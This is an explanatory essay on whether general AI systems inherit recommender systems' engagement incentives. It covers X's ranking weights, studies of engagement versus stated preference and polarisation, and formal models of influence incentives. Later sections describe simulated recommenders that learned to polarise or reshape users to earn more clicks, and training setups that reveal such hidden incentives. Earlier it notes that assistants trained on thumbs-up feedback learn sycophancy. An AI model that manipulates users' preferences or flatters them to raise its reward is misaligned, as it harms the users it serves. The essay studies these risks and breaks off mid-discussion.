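# Whether an advanced AI system would inherit the incentive problems of recommender systems, and whether it could be designed to avoid them

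## Recommender systems, engagement and what "inheriting" an incentive means

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos or posts, from a very large stock and orders them for a user. Examples include the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and the "For You" page of X (formerly Twitter). Search engines and shopping sites do a related job, but the user types a request first. Most large recommenders order items by how likely the user is to do something measurable, such as click, watch, reply, share or come back the next day. The industry calls all such measurable use engagement.

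Some of the companies that run recommender systems, including Meta, Google and xAI, also build general AI models that write text and code and carry out long tasks. Engagement is easy to measure and earns money for services funded by advertising, but it is a doubtful guide to what users want. A more capable system from the same companies might therefore be under the same pressure to increase engagement, and be better at doing so. Whether this happens depends on what exactly carries over from recommenders to general models, which is easier to work out after looking at how a working recommender operates.

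### How a feed ranks two posts

X is a convenient example because it publishes its code. Twitter released a first version in 2023, and in January 2026 X released the code for a new feed ranked by a neural network. Researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the January code was of little use to outsiders. In August X added the relative weights it gives to different user actions, though Kumari noted in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict which posts break the rules.

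The work starts with retrieval, which cuts millions of posts down to a manageable pool. According to the documentation X (2026) published with the code, the pool has two main sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix searches everything else. One part of Phoenix turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals go into the pool. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the screen.

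Next comes prediction. Phoenix also contains a transformer, the network design behind most of today's text-writing AI. It takes in the user's recent history and one candidate post, and it estimates the probability of each thing the user might do with that post. The documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen such actions, from liking to reporting; the August code has about sixty predictions. A simple formula then combines them:

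Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the August weights, which run from 20 for sharing a post by copying its link to −234 for reporting it. Suppose the feed has to order two posts for one viewer. In post A, a carpenter shows a finished bookcase, and in post B, somebody accuses the city council of corruption. The weights below are X's own, for six of the actions, and the probabilities are illustrative.

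| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.002 | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.0864 | 0.003 | −0.1296 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
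| **Score** | | | **0.0163** | | **0.0670** |

Post B scores four times as high as the bookcase post, though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. Its lead comes mostly from predicted replies, and people reply to things that annoy them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. But if the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap on post B rises from three in a thousand to five in a thousand, its score drops below zero and the bookcase post ranks first.

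The August weights in X's formula multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. When the weights came out, many users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and on 14 August X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this. Three days later, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) still described the weights as points per action. As Antipov explains, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have little effect without a very large weight.

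People at X choose the weights and keep changing them. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a later release weighted "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708. Those two changes alone would halve post B's lead. X also adjusts the sum afterwards, multiplying the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. To keep any one author from filling the feed, it reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third.

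The probabilities, by contrast, come from data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point about the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and called the design typical of the big platforms. He was glad that Twitter did not seem to predict dwell time (how long a user lingers on a post), because people linger over trash that they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does predict it, with a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

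### Proxies, rewards and feedback

The copied link is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Presumably nobody at X wants copied links for their own sake. The goal might be that users find the feed worth their time, or that they stay and see advertisements, and the same proxy can serve both goals until they diverge.

A reward is the number a learning system is trained to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward and adjusts so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent. According to X, its ranker instead learns to predict what a user will do with a single post, and a fixed formula sorts the predictions. Other recommenders do use reinforcement learning, and for them the planning horizon (how far into the future the rewards extend) matters. If the reward includes next month's visits,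 the system may have an influence incentive, meaning that it can score higher by changing the user's preferences, beliefs or mood than by serving them as they are.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Much of this training relies on judgments from paid raters or on tasks with checkable answers. User feedback training relies on signals from the model's own users, such as a thumbs up, a longer chat or a return visit. A thumbs up under a chatbot's answer is much the same kind of evidence as a like under a post.

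### Four things a later system could inherit

The ranking formula lets us distinguish four things that "inherit" can refer to: the objective, the training signal, the revenue model and the learned techniques.

The objective is the quantity that the system is built to increase, as expressed by the weights. If a company chose among a chatbot's possible replies by how long each would keep the conversation going, the chatbot would inherit the objective of a feed, even if it used none of the recommender's code.

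An AI system can inherit a recommender's training signal, the record of what users did, without inheriting its objective. A company may want honest answers and still train on thumbs up, because it has millions of them and they are free. If users reward agreement, the model learns sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Narayanan writes that, in general, two models with different algorithms and the same data behave far more alike than two models with the same algorithm and different data. Changing the algorithm therefore does little to prevent the inheritance if the new system is trained on the old kind of data.

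The revenue model is how the company gets paid. It influences the people who set the weights rather than the software directly. An assistant that shows advertisements has the same revenue model as a feed, however it was trained. An assistant funded by subscriptions does not, but it may still learn from thumbs-up ratings.

Learned techniques are whatever a model has learned works on people, such as showing them a grievance that reliably draws replies or a story that breaks off at the right moment. A new model can acquire them directly, if engineers build it from an older model's parameters or train it on what the older model selected. It can also learn them independently, since both models learn from the same human audience. "Inheritance" is a slightly misleading word for this second case, which requires no shared history, but the effect on the user is the same.

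Each of these can occur without the others, so there is no single yes or no answer to whether advanced AI inherits the problems of recommenders. The answer may differ even between two products of one company.

### The argument of Vendrov and Nixon

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually want, first saw the link between recommenders and general AI as an opportunity. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that work on recommenders would help to align far more general systems later. They used "aligned" mainly to describe a recommender that serves a user's reflective preferences, meaning what the user would endorse on later, informed consideration rather than what the user does in the moment.

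Their case rests on shared technical problems. Both kinds of system have to withstand manipulation, and recommenders are already under attack from intelligence agencies and from companies gaming search results. Both also have to learn values from what people say, get more out of scarce human judgments and explain their choices. Recommenders have so many users that a bad idea would fail quickly and visibly. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders might solve 1 to 10% of the general problem, though Vendrov had very low confidence that such numbers meant anything.

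Vendrov and Nixon also named ways in which success could backfire. It could create false confidence, because people who come to trust their feeds as honest and considerate may hand more decisions to AI, and the methods that worked for feeds may fail in stronger systems. The techniques are also dual-use, since a system that can reduce anger can also increase it, and one that understands a user's long-term goals has deep influence over that user's life. In the terms above, a technique for serving people is inherited as easily as one for hooking them, and how it is used depends on the system's objective. They also worried that partial alignment might leave faults that are worse and harder to detect. For example, a feed that reduces anger could also reduce warranted anger at a genocide.

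In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said he had checked its evidence that recommenders harm people and found it weak. Vendrov agreed, and a note added to the essay in 2021 describes that evidence as "quite weak and speculative". Shah also thought that anyone whose real aim was to align general AI should work on that directly. This is a strong objection to the essay as career advice, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that aligning recommenders and aligning general AI are overlapping problems, which could be true even if recommenders were the wrong place to start.

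An engineer on Netflix's recommender raised a different objection. He did not know how anyone would measure alignment with users' interests, and he pointed out that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions and so has no financial reason to maximise viewing. In theory, if people pay for what they want, the company's incentive is already the right one, but people also pay for things they regret. Still, his remark moves the discussion from the algorithm to the revenue model, which the essay had covered only briefly.

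### In what sense recommenders "built" AI

People sometimes say that recommender systems built advanced AI, and they can mean quite different things by it.

The most literal meaning of "inheriting" an incentive is financial. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, much of it shown beside recommended content, and that money pays for chips, data and engineers who can move to other projects. Vendrov and Nixon wrote in 2019 that thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power were devoted to engagement metrics. A Social Media Today columnist, reporting on X's January release, remarked that X has to maintain engagement to keep its AI projects going. The remark describes the dependence well, though it is no substitute for financial accounts. Such funding passes on a revenue model but does not by itself give the AI any objective.

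A bolder meaning is that a recommender might itself grow into a general system. Vendrov defended something close to this in the discussion of his essay, saying that recommenders that use reinforcement learning can already produce complex new sequences of actions to reach an objective. Shah asked how he knew, since in most cases Shah had seen, such systems seemed to repeat what had worked before, with game-playing programs like AlphaZero as possible exceptions. X's ranker does not support the bolder reading. It scores each post without reference to the other candidates and cannot plan a series of them. X also went in the opposite direction, from language model to recommender, by adapting the ranker's transformer from Grok-1, which xAI had released.

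Recommender systems and AI systems are now being developed together. X runs its feed on xAI's servers, and some companies have begun to let AI agents redesign their recommenders. In October 2026 Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that Facebook users can tell the feed in ordinary language what they want more or less of, and that language models make the ranking respond immediately. Vendrov and Nixon had proposed a recommender much like this seven years earlier, which would record a goal such as "become more physically fit" and adjust its suggestions to match. Facebook's version adds the user's words to what the company already infers from likes, comments and watching, but Meta doesn't say in the announcement which takes priority when they conflict.

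## How engagement departs from what users want

Facebook's choice between what users say and what they do matters only if the two differ widely. Vendrov and Nixon assumed that they do, writing that clicks and time spent are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Soon afterwards they mentioned damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation.

Much of the debate treats three separate claims as one. These are that engagement differs from users' reflective preferences, that the difference leaves users worse off, and that it polarises society. Somebody could accept the first claim and reject the other two, and whether an advanced AI system would inherit the problem depends mostly on the first. If watch time accurately reflected what people want on reflection, a more capable system that maximised it would simply serve people better. The claims about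 harm and polarisation affect how much is at stake.

### A model of a user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host wonders whether to refill it, but cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

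Kleinberg and colleagues model one user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and weighs the feed against whatever else the user could be doing. System 1 is faster, so if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one. System 2 decides whether to stay only when the item doesn't interest system 1. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so these preferences are a formal version of reflective preferences.

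Suppose the time spent on each item is worth 0.6 to the user, in the same units as the value the user gets from the item. Feed A gives a value of 1 per item, and the user views two items on average, for a net gain of 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Feed B gives only 0.5 per item, but the user views ten on average, for a net result of 10 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −1.0. A company that maximises session length picks feed B.

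To explain how a feed can hold somebody for ten items at a loss, the model divides a session into two phases. At first system 2 is interested. Each item has an average value of v, and after each one the interest survives with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 carries on with probability p at each step. This adds p/(1 − p) items that are worth nothing to system 2. If W is the cost of the time that one item takes, then on average:

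Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, a British word for the quality that makes people want more. Feed Y fits the formulas if the user gets five items with a value of 1 and then five with a value of 0, for an average of 0.5. The table adds two less moreish versions of feed Y. In every row, v is 1 and W is 0.6.

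| Feed | q | p | Items system 2 wants | Further items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Y, not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2.0 |
| Y, fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.77 | 5 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −1.0 |

Users become happier as a session lengthens from two items to five, but less happy as it lengthens from five to ten. A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell where this change occurs.

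Feed Y wins only if the user fails to foresee the loss. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 also decides whether to open the app and correctly expects what will happen, so the user would never open feed Y. With such a user, the company can raise p no further than about 0.77, where the session lasts 8.3 items and the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if moreishness is the only thing a platform varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Slightly beyond that level the user quits, so the company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, much as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

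The company in this model wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it assumes that what they do is what they want. The Netflix engineer's point about subscriptions is therefore only a partial answer, because a subscription business also has to infer what its customers value from their behaviour. The company also cannot simply remove all content that is hard to put down, because such content may be more enjoyable too. In that case, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge.

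All this is theory, and the model assumes that watching never changes the user, so it covers neither habit nor preference shift, which needs a separate model. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are what the user really wants. Rohin Shah gave a reason to doubt this in the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay. He suggested that people might be bad at judging in retrospect and remove all their "unvirtuous fun" until the feed became so dull that they stopped using it. The Netflix engineer described a similar puzzle. People say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows, and if more of them cancel when they are served what they say they want, it is unclear what they really wanted.

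A user with enough foresight might instead train the feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of a person who wants calm music at work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer's songs keep the user listening for ten tracks on average and calm music for two. An app that maximises listening will then keep offering the singer unless the user accepts fewer than one in five of those offers. By refusing, the user gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's objective.

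Shirali's users need to plan much less when they have a button that signals dislike and takes a little effort to press. X's "not interested" option is roughly such a button, and its large negative weight gives it some effect. But such a button only works if people press it, and according to the Netflix engineer, only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

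*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whether Twitter's engagement ranking shows users what they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a site for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

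The table gives the main differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings in the chronological feed varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |
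| Author's anger: all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger: political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |

The top row supports critics of engagement ranking less than they might expect, because users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall. The ranking did worse than chronological order only for political tweets. However, the ten most recent tweets are a weak baseline. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, yet users in the audit hardly wanted its tweets more. On this evidence, the gap between engagement and stated preference is real but modest, and it is clearest for political tweets.

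When shown the ranked feed, readers reported more of every emotion on the questionnaire, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the audit captured a single moment. The chronological feed also partly reflected the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. A quick answer about the fifteenth tweet in a row falls short of a reflective preference, though it comes closer than a click does. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side, so ranking by stated preferences has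 its own problems.

### Whether the gap harms users

Vendrov and Nixon tried to quantify the harm. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time per year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of life in full health every year. The 1% was a guess, which they called conservative.

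The evidence of harm that Shah found weak consisted of four links in the essay. Two led to news articles, which he disregards on principle. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, which he saw as unconnected to harm to relationships. The fourth reported that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but he saw no reason to blame recommenders when email could as easily be the cause. Shah still thought there might be a problem, but he argued that without a clear one to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change to a recommender will help or hurt. Vendrov conceded the point and said he should have given the harms less prominence, since his main argument did not depend on them.

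Experimenters have since produced better evidence, though much of it concerns whole platforms. Researchers typically pay a random group of people to deactivate their accounts and compare them with people who keep using theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. The paper on a later field experiment gives the main results in its title, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*. But people who leave Facebook give up their friends' posts, notifications and advertisements along with the ranking, so these experiments can't show which of them reduces well-being.

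Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the effect of ranking alone in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on life satisfaction either.

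This is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking makes people miserable within weeks. It is weaker evidence against the loss that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, which is time the user would rather have spent elsewhere. Somebody can lose half an hour a day this way and report the same life satisfaction as before.

### Whether ranking polarises

Researchers usually measure polarisation as affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The largest set of experiments on the subject took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta researchers and independent academics ran the experiments together and described the findings in four papers (Garcia, 2023, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*).

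Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Removing the algorithm therefore did not improve the feed in every respect. The users' polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

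Nyhan and colleagues ran another of the experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For 23,377 Facebook users they cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, yet none of eight measures of attitude moved, affective polarisation among them. Removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to the summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

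The evidence from YouTube is similar. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a starting video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some people got two recommendations that took the same side as the last video and two that took the other side, while the rest got three and one.

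The lopsided recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12 points. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the same study, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. The scale was sensitive enough to register small changes, since the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and the choice of starting video moved moderates by considerably more than that.

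The slanted feed also did not reliably increase engagement. Moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7 minutes longer in one study, while those who started with a conservative video watched for 5 minutes less in another. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not grow more extreme from one video to the next, so they had to assemble increasingly extreme sequences themselves for the fourth experiment. They stress that sessions of about 23 minutes on two familiar issues cannot rule out effects over years, or on a small number of vulnerable people.

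Like the studies before it, the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed no effect of the ranking on affective polarisation, and the estimate was precise. But the ranking did affect opinions. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of current issues. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect in either direction.

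Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them conservative activists, and users who followed those accounts kept seeing them in the chronological feed. If so, the 2020 experiments could not have found much, because they switched the algorithm off for people who had already built their lists of accounts under its influence over years of use. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure.

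A shift of opinion in one direction isn't polarisation, and it isn't obviously a result of maximising engagement. X's algorithm favoured posts with far more likes and replies, but Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants. They also cite an independent experiment that changed affective polarisation by moving posts full of partisan animosity up or down in X's feed. So ranking can affect how people feel about their political opponents when designed to, although X's own ranking did not measurably do so in seven weeks.

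That last result seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which readers thought worse of their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. But those readers reported their feelings right after each tweet, and the reaction may fade.

These field experiments share another weakness, which Milli and colleagues point out in both their own work and Meta's. The experiments change the feed for some users and leave the rest of the platform as it was. If engagement ranking leads politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, people with chronological feeds read those posts too, and comparing the two groups will miss the effect.

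## When optimisation rewards changing the user

People pick up tastes, habits and opinions from what they watch, although Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that watching never changes the user. A system that maximises total minutes watched over more than one session therefore has an incentive to cause any such change that makes people watch more. This influence incentive exists even if nobody at the company wants it and the system has no understanding of people.

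### One session or three

Suppose a video service can show a user one of two kinds of content. Content A yields 10 minutes of watching in every session. Content B yields 8 minutes the first time and 15 minutes each time after that. Content B might be a drama that takes an episode to get into, or a stream of complaints about a group of people the user had never thought about.

| Minutes watched | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
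|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Content B | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 |

A system that maximises the minutes in a single session shows content A, while one that maximises the minutes over three sessions shows content B, which loses 2 minutes in the first session but gains 5 in each later one.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less by means of a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The next session then counts γ times as much as the present one, and the session after that γ² times as much. Content B wins if:

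8 + 15γ + 15γ² > 10 + 10γ + 10γ²

This simplifies to 5γ + 5γ² > 2, which holds when γ is greater than about 0.31, so only a very short-sighted system would choose content A. The system would choose content B even if its designers valued the next session only a third as much as the present one.

Short-sightedness also gives the user only limited protection. A system that optimises only the present session would not choose to show content B for the first time. But recommenders try things out, and if this one shows B once, B will then earn 15 minutes against 10 for the alternative, so the system will keep showing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar in a simulation. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted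 one did the same to a lesser degree. The paper also proposes a way to penalise such shifts.

### The incentive as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a method for finding such incentives before anyone trains a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has decision nodes for what the system chooses, structure nodes for facts about the world, and utility nodes for the quantities that training is meant to increase. The video example has two chains of arrows:

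Content shown → minutes in this session

Content shown → user's taste → minutes in later sessions

A system can have an incentive to control the user's taste only if a path of arrows leads from a decision node, through taste, to a utility node. Minutes in the present session are always a utility node. If the designers also reward minutes in later sessions, those minutes are a utility node too, and the path from content through taste to later minutes meets the condition. If they reward only the present session, that path doesn't lead to anything the system is trained to increase. The arrows are the same in both cases, because the content changes the user either way.

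Everitt and colleagues base the rule on a thought experiment about a system that shows political or apolitical posts. The post affects the user's opinion, and both affect clicks. The thought experiment keeps the post the same but gives the user the opinion they would have formed after seeing a different one. If the number of clicks changes, the system can influence clicks through the user's opinion. In this diagram, the opinion changes before the system counts the click, so the incentive can exist within a single step. An example would be a headline that makes people angry enough to tap on it.

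A path in the diagram makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. If content B rose from 8 minutes to only 9, the diagram would be the same, but B would total 26 minutes over three sessions and the system would have no incentive to show it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, therefore also require that the change in the user raise the expected reward.

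The method also depends on a correct diagram, and Kasirzadeh and Evans show how easy it is to leave out a node. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram that contains only the recorded clicks misses this difference, so it needs a node for the user's hidden interests. Recommendations can change those interests, which in turn affect later clicks and therefore the reward. The recommender can use this path by learning that some sequences of articles bring more clicks than others, even if it has no concept of an "interest".

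### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a system would find such a path by trial and error. The recommender makes 30 consecutive recommendations to one user. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns one point per click. Each simulated user has a hidden probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The population also contains a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The recommender's only inputs are the number of articles it has shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked.

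The simulated users can change because of one rule. When a left-wing or right-wing user gets an article from the opposite side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that probability at 75%.

Under this rule, an unpopular recommendation can increase total clicks. Suppose the factor is 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks on average, because the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. But it also raises the 40% to 44%, which adds an average of 0.04 clicks for each left-wing article shown from then on. The total gain exceeds the loss if at least eight recommendations remain.

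The recommender used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation. It learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their preferences. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than before. Right-leaning users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the rule does not affect, got centrist articles. The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the recommender on four partisan users it had not been trained on.

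Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't change users. This recommender clearly meets the definition, since nothing else could explain why it shows the user a long run of articles they dislike.

However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the strategy performed only about as well as a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per article. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The simple rule also polarises some users by accident, because about a third of its random articles come from the other side, and it then benefits from that polarisation.

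The result also depends on the assumption that users' views harden when they see the other side's articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. But in the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, users who saw more from the other side did not become measurably more polarised. If most users respond like that, this particular strategy would not benefit a recommender.

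Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gave the simulated users a different psychology. Their views shift towards content close to their own and away from opposing content, and they leave if they get too many poor recommendations. Sparr trained several recommenders and tested each on 1,000 users, with up to 500 recommendations per user. One recommender earned points from clicks and lost a point when a user left. It changed beliefs little on average, and users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a simple rule much like the one above.

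Sparr rewarded another recommender only for clicks on far-left and far-right content. It drove users towards the two extremes, and they still clicked on 59% of what it showed them. In this simulation, a recommender designed to maximise clicks had no incentive to radicalise people, but radicalising them lowered the click rate by only one percentage point. An owner who wanted to shift opinion for other reasons would therefore lose little engagement by doing it.

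### How selection restores a long horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how shortening the horizon, by rewarding a system only for immediate results, can fail to stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a recommender changes its audience. A recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also if its users become more predictable or the unpredictable ones leave.

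Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the learning algorithm would tend to discover that it does, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. A short horizon hides the incentive without removing it, and another part of the training process can reveal it.

The experiments tested population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a system and, at regular intervals, replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and make small random changes to the settings. For example, suppose twenty short-sighted copies of the video recommender each have their own users. Nineteen show content A, and one happens to start with content B. After three sessions, that one has collected 38 minutes per user and the others 30, so the engineers copy it. No copy received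 a reward for future sessions, but the engineers compared the copies on their totals across all three sessions, which included the later effects of earlier choices.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a system plays against its own previous move. The table gives the reward for each move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
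| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the present round by 0.5 and lowers the reward in the next by 1. A system that optimises only for present reward should therefore defect every time. The designers want defection in this test because cooperating, like showing content B, means giving up reward now to improve the system's own circumstances later.

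Systems trained individually passed the test and rarely settled on cooperation. Under population-based training, large populations often failed it, even though each system's own training still rewarded only the present round. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections. A second test, in which a deliberately wrong prediction makes later predictions easier, gave similar results.

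Selection had this effect even when it took place after every round, which meant the comparison covered no more time than the systems' own reward did. The table suggests that this happened because each round's score partly depends on the previous round's move. A system that always cooperates scores 0 in each round and one that always defects scores −0.5, so a comparison over a single round favours the cooperator. When Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with an algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

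Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict which article a user would click. In half of the trials, a selection step replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every ten rounds.

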